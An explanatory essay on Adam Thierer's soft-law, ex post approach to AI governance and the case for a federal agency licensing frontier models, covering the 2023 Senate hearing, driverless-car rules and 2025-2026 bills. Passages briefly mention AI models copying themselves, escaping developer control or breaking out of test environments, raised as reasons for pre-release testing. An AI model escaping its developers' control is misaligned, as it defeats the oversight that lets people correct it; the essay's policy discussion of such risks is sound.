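# Adam Thierer's soft-law proposals and the case for a federal AI licensing agency

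## What did Thierer propose in April 2023?

Since 2023, American policymakers and researchers have disagreed about whether the federal government needs a new agency to license the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Supporters want companies to get a government permit before they develop or release such a model. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, is one of the idea's most persistent critics. He would rather rely on voluntary standards, existing agencies, and legal action after something goes wrong. He set out this approach in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, a 40-page study that R Street published in April 2023. Witnesses and senators called for a licensing agency at a Senate hearing a month later, so Thierer was responding in the study to older proposals for an AI regulator. He replied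 to the hearing in later pieces.

In a filing to the Commerce Department, *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Thierer describes R Street as nonprofit and nonpartisan and mentions his seat on a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI. According to the notes for a podcast interview, *Where AI Regulation Can Go Wrong*, he spent 12 years at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and also worked for the libertarian Cato Institute and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

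Thierer's argument depends on distinguishing hard law from soft law, and ex ante regulation from ex post remedies. Hard law means statutes, binding regulations and court judgments. Soft law, in a definition Thierer takes from legal scholars at Arizona State University, means norms such as codes, standards and guidance that set expectations for conduct but that government cannot directly enforce. Ex ante regulation sets rules that a company must meet before it builds or releases a product, while ex post remedies, such as recalls and lawsuits, apply after harm or deception. Thierer accepts a good deal of hard law if it applies ex post. He wants soft law to handle most day-to-day governance, and he would try soft law and ex post remedies before adding ex ante rules.

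### Why he expects hard law to fall short

Many people had proposed a new regulator by early 2023. Andrew Tutt had called in 2016 for "an FDA for algorithms", referring to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies may sell them. Ryan Calo had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission, and Anton Korinek an AI Control Council. Bill de Blasio, while mayor of New York, wanted a federal agency to oversee automation and protect jobs. In Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have made developers assess the effects of their systems and file the results with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency. Thierer objects that supporters of such proposals treat regulation as a matter of time and political will, and greatly underestimate the practical obstacles.

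The pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it, is the most important of these. A federal agency needs months, and often years, to write a formal rule. In that time a company can bring out a new product, leaving the agency with a rule for one that people have stopped using. Thierer adds that public demand widens the gap, because once people have a useful tool they expect a better one soon, and regulators cannot easily take the tool away.

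AI is also hard to define for legal purposes. It is a general-purpose technology that almost every industry will use, and its boundaries keep moving. A driverless car is a computer on wheels, but it is also a car, and many older laws already cover cars. If one government regulates strictly, developers can move to another that treats them better, which Thierer calls innovation arbitrage. He also regards Congress as too partisan and dysfunctional to pass broad technology laws, even some with wide support. Agencies had already fallen behind on the plans that earlier AI laws and executive orders required.

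Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Deadlock is a reason to expect that Congress will not pass hard law, but it has no bearing on whether such a law would work. The pacing problem is a serious objection to detailed technical rules written for one generation of product. It is a weaker objection to a law that requires each company to give a regulator its own evidence of safety, because companies can update that evidence as their products change.

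### Codes, standards and audits

Instead of new rules, Thierer proposes many kinds of soft law. They include agency guidance, voluntary codes, trial schemes in which regulators relax their usual requirements, and multi-stakeholder processes in which companies, researchers, advocates and officials negotiate voluntary practices. The FTC and a Commerce Department agency had already used such negotiations to push for privacy codes for mobile apps. Thierer also counts pressures from outside government, such as insurers, the press and a company's own reputation.

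Many sets of principles for AI already existed. A Swiss team that compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines in 2019 found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. The Arizona State scholars counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2016 to 2019, and governments had started more than a third of them. Yet in a 2022 survey of 225 AI startups, only 58 percent had adopted a set of principles. Thierer reports all three figures and concedes that this first phase was "aspirational" and that signing a list of principles is not enough. He also suspects that there are too many competing efforts.

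Thierer proposes turning AI ethics into a profession. His model is the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which trains and certifies privacy officers. Its credentials have become widely accepted in data-driven industries, although the United States has no general federal privacy law. Certified ethics officers would make sure their companies meet the standards of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the engineers' association IEEE. Companies that met those standards would earn a seal of approval, much as British products have earned the Kitemark since 1903.

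Some companies had already tried outside ethics boards. Google closed one in 2019, just over a week after announcing it, because of protests about its members. In 2022 the police contractor Axon announced a plan for drones armed with Tasers against the advice of its AI ethics board. Nine members resigned, and Axon halted the project. Thierer counts such boards among useful internal checks, but Axon's board prevailed only through public resignations. Such pressure depends on outsiders learning what a company plans to do.

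The distinction between voluntary and mandatory measures matters most to Thierer in his discussion of audits and impact assessments, on pages 27 to 33 of the study. An audit here is a review, before or after launch, of how well a system matches stated values or commitments. Thierer favours audits but opposes making them compulsory. He cites as a warning the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires environmental impact statements for major federal actions and which some scholars have proposed as a model for AI. Those statements were sometimes shorter than ten pages at first. They now average more than 600 pages and take an average of four and a half years to complete, and a few have taken 17 years or longer. Developers may update an algorithm weekly or even daily, so an audit that took that long would be obsolete well before it was finished.

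The comparison fits best with the many academic schemes that involved formal certification by a regulator, which can take a long time. It fits the Algorithmic Accountability Act less well. By Thierer's own description, the Act would have had developers carry out assessments and file them. Filing costs money but does not by itself delay a launch.

Thierer also objects that officials could bend compulsory audits to political ends, however quickly the regulator works. An accountant can check whether a ledger adds up, but no formula gives the correct amount of privacy, safety or fairness in an algorithm, which leaves officials room to interpret those terms as they like. Thierer recalls how the Federal Communications Commission used to send broadcasters letters of inquiry about their programming, which people in the trade called "regulation by raised eyebrow". The commission could shape what stations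 aired without revoking a licence or defending itself in court. Both parties in Congress already accused social media companies of rigging their algorithms, so his fear that compulsory audits would become a weapon in that fight is reasonable.

The voluntary version would build on existing guidance, especially the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Thierer expects companies to take part because audits help them avoid lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers. The FTC or a state attorney general can act if a company breaks its promise to follow a code. But a company that adopts no code has made no such promise, so the authorities would have to base a case on some other unfair or deceptive act.

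### Remedies after the fact

The United States has no Federal Computer Commission, Thierer points out, and yet people who suffer harm from a computer have plenty of law to turn to. He argues that most writing on AI governance ignores how much of this law already covers AI:

- The FTC can pursue "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which include false claims about what an AI product can do. State attorneys general and consumer agencies police unfair practices too.
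- Federal agencies can recall vehicles, medical devices and other consumer products. In February 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required Tesla to update the "full self-driving" software on more than 300,000 cars.
- Courts can hold developers liable for negligence, defective design or failure to warn, and can enforce contracts. Thierer's worry about this branch of law is that it may burden developers too heavily, since Americans sue so readily.
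- Civil rights statutes forbid discrimination in employment, housing and credit, whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. Separate laws protect medical, financial and children's data.
- Insurers can demand safer practice from the companies they cover, as they have done in cybersecurity, where their demands pushed many organisations to improve their defences.

Ex post law deters best when a victim can trace the harm to its source and the company can afford to pay for it. Most of Thierer's examples, such as a faulty car, a refused loan, and a misleading advertisement, meet both conditions.

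Thierer proposes a modest role for government. Two Commerce Department agencies, NIST and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), would form a standing working group on AI. Whenever a problem arose, officials would bring the parties together to work out best practices among themselves. The group would have no power to compel anyone. Thierer presents this as the easier alternative to an "expensive and cumbersome new regulatory bureaucracy". Government would also teach the public about AI in the hope of calming fears of it.

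These proposals rest on a default that Thierer calls permissionless innovation. In a companion study from March 2023, *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, he explains that new AI ventures may generally go ahead under this default and are treated as "innocent until proven guilty". In the April study he applies it to AI policy, moving towards restriction only as need arises. He also concedes twice that some ex ante constraints "may eventually become more necessary", but he does not set out what evidence would show that the time had come. It is therefore unclear how far he and the supporters of licensing disagree about principle and how far about timing.

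### Driverless cars, in Washington and in California

The study's main example is the driverless car. In September 2016 NHTSA said it was considering pre-market approval for highly automated vehicles, modeled on aviation, under which companies could not sell a vehicle until the agency had assessed and approved it. NHTSA admitted that this would need new legislation and a large increase in its resources. According to an appendix to its policy, aviation certification typically took three to five years, and the Boeing 787's took eight years and 200,000 hours of staff time. The 787 is an extreme case, but even three years is a long time for software. Thierer argues that similar delays for driverless cars would lead to more deaths, because human drivers kill and injure so many people.

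The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, then quietly dropped the idea. It issued guidance instead, including "Vision for Safety 2.0" in 2017 and "Automated Vehicles 3.0" in 2018. The guidance listed what manufacturers "should consider", whereas the older rulebooks had said what they "shall" do. The department set up a council for unconventional transport technologies in 2019, and the Biden administration mostly continued this approach. NHTSA could still recall cars that proved unsafe. Thierer concludes that this approach "can be a model for other algorithmic sectors".

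This account leaves out state permits. Thierer notes at one point that the guidance sets the rules "at the federal level", but in the next paragraph he describes soft law as the main force behind the rules of the United States as a whole. When he wrote, California already required companies to get permission from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars, and separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in them. In October 2023, six months after the study came out, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The DMV could take the cars off the road at once because Cruise needed its permission to run them.

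California has since tightened its system. Under regulations the DMV completed in April 2026, a manufacturer advances in stages and must complete 50,000 miles on public roads without a human driver before moving from driverless testing to deployment, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It must also describe its safety case, a reasoned argument that the vehicle is safe. The DMV reviews the safety case and may consult outside experts. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a formal notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The utilities commission's requirements for robotaxis remain in force, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

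The state used these powers in 2026, when the DMV barred the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from state freeways after several had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A new state law also allows fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from companies from 2028, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

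Driverless trucks offer some support for Thierer's point about arbitrage. California did not allow heavy driverless trucks until its 2026 regulations, and many Californian companies tested theirs in states such as Texas instead, according to the trade site Carrier Atlas. In this case, though, new binding rules opened the state to the trucks. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first testing permits in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

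Federal policy in 2026 is still largely what Thierer described, though it has begun to shift. Officials continue to rely on persuasion. In July the Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Binding federal standards do govern how manufacturers build cars, but the department is loosening them. In June it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated vehicles, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. But it is also working on new safety requirements for how the cars drive, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes. In September it promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency"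 in a press release, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, but no such standard is binding yet.

The example still supports part of Thierer's case. The federal government never adopted aviation-style approval for driverless taxis, but they still reached the public, and their safety record looks good. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in July 2026 that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, a result that Thierer's colleague Steven Greenhut cites in the R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*. California also gave the work of regulating them to two existing agencies, and Thierer would have wanted it to avoid creating a new one.

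But the example does not show that soft law was enough. Two of the four cities in the crash study, San Francisco and Los Angeles, are in California, where Waymo needed permits to carry passengers. We cannot tell from the combined figure whether those permits made the cars safer or only delayed them. Getting permission has also not always taken several years. Waymo asked the utilities commission in January 2026 for permission to expand from six counties to 18 and got an answer in August, which Greenhut calls fairly quick by the standards of the state's bureaucracy. But Waymo was already an established operator, and a newcomer would first have to go through the DMV's testing stages.

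## What would a federal licensing agency have done?

On 16 May 2023, about a month after Thierer's study came out, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said Congress had missed its chance on social media and had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real".

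All three witnesses wanted new rules, but only two wanted a new regulator. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggesting licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities". When the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any project above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as tests of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

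Altman was less definite in his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is a much lighter duty than licensing, since a company that registers only has to tell the government what it is doing.

Altman proposed exempting small developers from the heaviest requirements. He did not want a new law to hold back small companies, open-source projects or researchers working at a modest scale, though he thought some rules might still apply to them. He said it would be easiest to draw the line by the amount of computing power that went into a model, but he did not offer a number. He said a line based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, would be harder to draw but more accurate.

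Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a company released an AI system to a very large number of people. An agency would then monitor the product in use and have the power to recall it. Marcus thought the job might need a cabinet-level organisation because there were so many risks and the field was so technical. He also insisted that independent scientists take part in the reviews, and complained that the large companies' preferred plan "boils down to trust us".

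Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses, and to leave the underlying technology alone. Under her proposal, companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and assess the impact of high-risk systems. Her position is the closest of the three to Thierer's, and she sat on the same Chamber of Commerce commission, but he opposes the compulsory impact assessments she asked for.

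The subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, doubted that an agency would stay independent of the industry and asked why Congress should not just let people sue AI companies. Marcus replied that lawsuits would be too slow. Four months later, Hawley backed a licensing plan that also included a right to sue.

### How a licence works

A licence is permission that a government can refuse, limit or withdraw. A law that requires one for AI must say who needs it. A company can estimate the computing power for a training run before it starts, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. A licence to develop a model therefore has to depend mainly on computing power or a forecast of the model's abilities, while a licence to release one can depend on test results. Thresholds based on computing power go out of date because better algorithms let developers get the same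 abilities from a smaller training run.

A company above the threshold would apply to the agency, describing the model, the dangers it had looked for, and its protections against misuse and theft. The agency might test the model itself, send in outside experts, or check the company's own results. It could then approve the model, refuse it, or attach conditions, such as a limited first release, stronger security, or a duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI was already doing some of this voluntarily in 2023. Altman describes more than six months of testing before the release of GPT-4, including a preliminary outside evaluation of its ability to act autonomously. Under a licensing law, OpenAI could not have decided alone that the results were good enough.

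After the agency granted a licence, its inspectors would check that the company was keeping to the conditions, and a major change to the model could require a new review. If the company broke the conditions, or a serious danger came to light, the agency could suspend the licence, as California's DMV did with Cruise. Suspension works well when the company runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off, but badly once the company has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run, because anyone may have copied them.

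Three other kinds of oversight are easy to confuse with licensing:

- Registration gives the government information but no veto. The FRONTIER Act, as two House members first introduced it in July 2026, worked mostly this way. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it would have set up a public registry of developers and required them to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell officials about critical safety incidents. A developer that broke the rules could have faced a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day.
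- Pre-market approval covers one product, so a drug maker needs a fresh approval from the FDA for its next drug. A licence can also cover a company, a building or a continuing activity, so a regulator can supervise how a company trains its models as well as what it sells.
- An audit produces a finding. An auditor may conclude that a model fails a safety standard, but cannot stop its release unless a law or contract attaches that consequence to the finding.

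Altman's plan combined several of these, with a licence for the project, a test for each model and an audit of the result. Marcus mainly asked for pre-market approval, followed by monitoring. Later writers have called all of it "licensing", which hides a difference in how early the government would step in.

### Three designs from 2023

Microsoft published the first detailed design nine days after the hearing, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. The blueprint divided AI into layers. Existing laws and agencies would handle most applications, while a new agency would license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Developers would notify the agency before a large training run, assess the risks, and have internal and external experts test the model before release. Data-centre operators would have to meet security requirements and know who their customers were.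 Cloud companies, including Microsoft, would therefore have needed a licence to run these models even when someone else had built them.

In July, 24 researchers led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Several worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and another, Anton Korinek, had earlier proposed an AI Control Council. Their plan started with safety standards, and with registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing. Licensing was one of several ways to enforce the standards. They considered a licence to deploy a frontier model and, more tentatively, a licence to develop one. They thought either would be too burdensome for the models of 2023, so people who cite the paper as a call for immediate licensing overstate it. Licensing would become justified, in their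 view, only if the danger grew and lighter measures looked inadequate.

In September, Blumenthal and Hawley went further in a one-page framework for legislation. It would have covered general-purpose models like GPT-4, which was already on the market, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Companies would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The senators also proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, which partly addressed the worry Hawley had raised at the hearing.

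| Design | Who would need a licence | For what | From whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May | Developers above a capability threshold | Developing and releasing models | A new agency | Loss of the licence |
| Microsoft, May | Developers of highly capable models, and operators of their data centres | Developing and deploying models, and running the data centres | A new agency | No scale of penalties |
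| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Developers of frontier models, if the risks become severe enough | Deployment, and possibly development | A regulator, new or existing | Sanctions, with the amounts left open |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Developers of models like GPT-4, or of models for high-risk uses | Developing those models | An independent oversight body | Action by that body and private lawsuits, with no amounts given |

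The 2023 designs are outlines. None of them specified how long the agency could take to decide on an application, or how dangerous a model had to be for the agency to refuse it a license, so a critic can reasonably assume procedures as slow as aviation's and a supporter can assume much faster ones.

### Why supporters wanted permission first

Anderljung and colleagues gave the fullest argument, which rests on three features of frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them until after release. Released models are hard to keep from causing harm because users keep finding ways around their safeguards. And models spread quickly through theft, publication or imitation, so a developer may soon lose control of a dangerous ability.

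The last of these is the best reason to act before release, since the recalls Thierer relies on cannot bring back a file that thousands of people have copied. The other two features support compulsory testing more clearly than they support a permit. If a company tests thoroughly and holds back a dangerous model on its own, a permit adds little. A permit matters when the company and the public disagree about how much risk is acceptable, or when a competitor's launch pressures the company to release.

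Altman gave a simpler reason at the hearing: "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He also conceded in writing that OpenAI could not foresee every misuse or failure of a model, and had to learn from how people used it. Some problems will therefore appear only after launch, which weakens the case for a single approval beforehand and strengthens the case for a licence with continuing conditions.

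By 2026 supporters of licensing could point to events as well as forecasts. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said more mildly that developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before a wide release. That September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others in a letter to the Senate's leaders. The letter cited a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents and asked for binding standards written by government, with compulsory independent audits, but did not ask for licences (ARI, 2026). The incidents strengthen the case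 for outside checks, but supporters of licensing still have to show why binding standards and audits would not be enough.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Licensing lost support after 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes growing federal worry about overregulation and an emerging consensus that developers should publish their safety frameworks. Altman also changed his position, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

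Hawley and Blumenthal followed up in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's code and weights. A company that deployed such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but models would not have to pass the tests to be deployed. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, so Congress could decide on licensing later, using the test results. Congress has not enacted the Act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation.

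Three stronger proposals existed by early December 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that all three would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Only the MONITOR Act would require government approval before every release it covers. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on 3 December. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for placing independent monitors inside AI companies. He pointed to Congress's failure to regulate social media, as Blumenthal had in 2023.

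The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model but would not require approval for each one. Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 2 December and have yet to introduce it formally. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The 2023 designs contained nothing so far-reaching. The Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most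 of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

The revised FRONTIER Act also lets the government block models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version had Republican and Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and aimed partly to set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan is now leading the stronger version without Obernolte, though the two are still talking.

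The difference between approving and blocking matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. If the law requires approval, the company has to wait, whereas if it only lets officials block a model, the release can go ahead unless they act in time. But a law that requires approval is not always stricter, because an agency with vague standards could approve almost everything. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three because of its standards, resident evaluators and liability rules.

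Some government approval already happens without a statute. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and launched it widely only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this government approval in practice, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. A statute could add published criteria and a right of appeal, which companies lack under an informal arrangement.

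In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

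None of these proposals is law, and any that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control the next Congress, which may help Schiff and Trahan, but sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

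## Is a new agency needed, and whom would it serve?

Thierer responded to the licensing proposals on 16 May 2023, the day of the Senate hearing, with an essay called "Here Come the Code Cops", according to a list of his writings on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog. In the subtitle, he warned of an "FDA for Algorithms" and "AI Occupational Licensing". In June he and Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, published *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, an essay for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group. They argue that a new agency would bring no expertise that the government lacks and would probably end up favouring the largest AI companies.

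Thierer defended this position in a September debate at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Two of the other speakers, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the moderator, Anton Korinek, had helped write the July paper of the same name by Anderljung and colleagues. The panel also included Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, gave an interview before the panel.

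### Where the expertise is

Congress usually creates an agency because specialists know more about a subject than legislators do. Thierer and Chilson say AI is too broad to be one subject. Its risks in transport or policing have little in common with its risks in music or gaming, and specialists in each field already work at dozens of agencies. Several of those agencies can also recall unsafe products. An agency in charge of every use of AI would have to become "a miniature version of all of government".

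That is a good argument against a regulator for all of AI, but most of the 2023 licensing plans focused on frontier models. Thierer and Chilson concede that bringing technical experts together in one place may have some advantage. The concession matters because whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control is largely a technical question that arises before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

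At Brookings, Hadfield agreed that existing agencies and the courts could do a good deal, but she saw no legal structure for AI systems that act on their own in markets and politics. She also thought the government could no longer keep track of the technology, because academics could not rebuild or test the largest models in their own laboratories and companies no longer disclosed the kind of detail they had given about GPT-3.

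Thierer replied that he could think of no technology that people had studied so thoroughly before its widespread use. He recalled that when he worked on telecommunications policy in 1996, people barely mentioned the internet. He may be right about the amount of study, but officials cannot use public research on AI in general to determine what a particular unreleased model can do.

### A hiring tool and a dangerous model

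Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants, and the software rejects qualified women more often than men. Existing law clearly makes this the responsibility of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. The EEOC had issued guidance on AI shortly before the June essay. It can investigate and sue the employer, and a rejected applicant can also sue. A court can order the employer to change its practices and compensate the people it turned away.

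All of that comes after the harm. New York City tried to act earlier by requiring employers to get a bias audit of such tools. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.6, well below the EEOC's rule of thumb of 0.8. Guha, Lawrence and their Stanford colleagues report in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that the city twice delayed enforcement because so many people asked what the law required. They also point out that the audit does not test whether the employer could have used a less discriminatory tool, which a plaintiff would usually have to prove in court.

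A licensing agency would add little to the oversight of a hiring tool that may discriminate against women. Altman's plan would have covered the tool only if the model behind it exceeded the licensing threshold, and testing that model before release would not show how one employer's version treats women. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework might have covered hiring as a high-risk use, but the new regulator would then have done much the same job as the EEOC.

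Suppose a developer has finished a general-purpose model that could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Making the weapon is already illegal, so the police can arrest anyone who tries. The FTC can sue the developer if it lied about its safeguards. Victims could sue too, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. But it is hard to say whose job it is to examine the model before its release. The FDA regulates drugs and medical devices, and a chatbot that answers questions about viruses is normally neither. Lieu had asked the energy secretary about openly released models, because her department deals with nuclear proliferation. The government intervened over individual models in 2026, including one of Anthropic's in June, but Congress has not given any agency the general task of reviewing models before release.

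Under a licensing law, the developer would have to submit its test results to the agency first. The agency could ask biologists to measure how much further a novice gets with the model than with a search engine. It could then refuse the licence, or grant it on condition that the developer keeps the weights private and blocks certain requests. If the safeguards failed later, it could suspend the licence.

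Guha and colleagues think this may be the wrong place to intervene. They discuss a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour questioning chatbots. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and outlined how to produce them. But Guha's team found similar pointers on Wikipedia, and they suggest investigating the laboratories that can make pathogens and the companies that supply them. Their comparison was fair for the chatbots of 2023, but it is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026. Controls on laboratories and suppliers would be useful whatever model an attacker used, but they could fail, which is a reason to have checks on the model as well.

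Thierer's answer for cases where no agency is responsible is to take an inventory of existing rules and then fill any gaps with "targeted remedies". He recommended this at a congressional hearing in June 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *Witnesses warn lawmakers against overregulating AI at joint economics hearing*. He and Chilson had similarly advised Congress to build on existing agencies first. But a law that let the Commerce Department block models with dangerous biological abilities would build on an existing agency and still give the government a veto over releases. Their argument about expertise is relevant to which agency should hold such a power, but not to whether the government should have it.

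### Agencies, companies and Congress

Lieu wanted regulators because Congress is slow. He had spent more than two years on one facial recognition bill, and thought Congress could not pass a separate law for every harmful use of AI. An agency's staff can work on the subject every day, he argued, and "if regulators make a mistake, you don't need another act of Congress". Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had argued at the May hearing that an agency would be "more nimble", according to Vice. Lieu did not mind whether Congress created one agency or strengthened eight existing ones, and had proposed a commission of experts to advise on the choice.

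This does not solve the pacing problem. Lieu was comparing agencies with Congress, while Thierer compares them with companies, and an agency can easily be faster than Congress but slower than companies. Licensing also adds a delay that ordinary rules do not, because the company has to wait for a decision.

The FDA's record suggests that such delays can shrink. Guha and colleagues cite a median review time for new drugs of 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, but researchers found that the FDA may have saved some of that time by relying on less evidence. For medical devices that use AI, the agency has begun to approve some future updates in advance, so that makers do not have to apply again for each one. The Stanford team doubt that the FDA's methods and timetable would suit frontier models, which have many more uses than a medical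 device.

Existing agencies also have trouble keeping up. New York delayed repeatedly before settling the rules for one kind of audit of one kind of software. The pacing problem is therefore not unique to a new agency, though it counts most heavily against licensing if every update needs a new decision.

### Who gains from a licence

Thierer and Chilson think that an agency that regulates a single industry runs the highest risk of regulatory capture, partly because the agency and the established companies both prefer to avoid disruption. Those companies would also help shape the first rules, and could benefit from expensive ones. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay, say, $20 million to comply, but that bill could stop a startup from launching. The essay describes how warmly senators treated Altman at the hearing, where Dick Durbin of Illinois called it "historic" that technology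 companies were asking for regulation.

Altman replied that "regulatory capture is bad" and that the rules should exempt models below a capability threshold, according to the Mammoth Times. A threshold would protect a startup that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, but not one trying to build its own frontier model, the competitor the leading companies have most reason to fear. As thresholds based on computing power went out of date, the agency would either miss some capable models or lower the threshold and cover smaller companies.

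The evidence from other industries is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite research that links lobbying by doctors' groups to more licensing of health care jobs, and a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million. That figure covers research and development, so it does not show how much of the cost is due to regulation, let alone capture. They also cite studies that found licensing improved the quality of previously unregulated health services.

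A regulator with a veto has some power over large companies too. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that a drug company makes more of its profit from its newest products, so even a rich one has good reason to keep the FDA's trust. AI developers would be in much the same position because they also depend on a stream of new models. But Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that this kind of regulation may work best in an industry with only a few large companies, because officials can monitor all of them. This complicates the case for licensing, since critics expect a licensing agency to make such concentration permanent.

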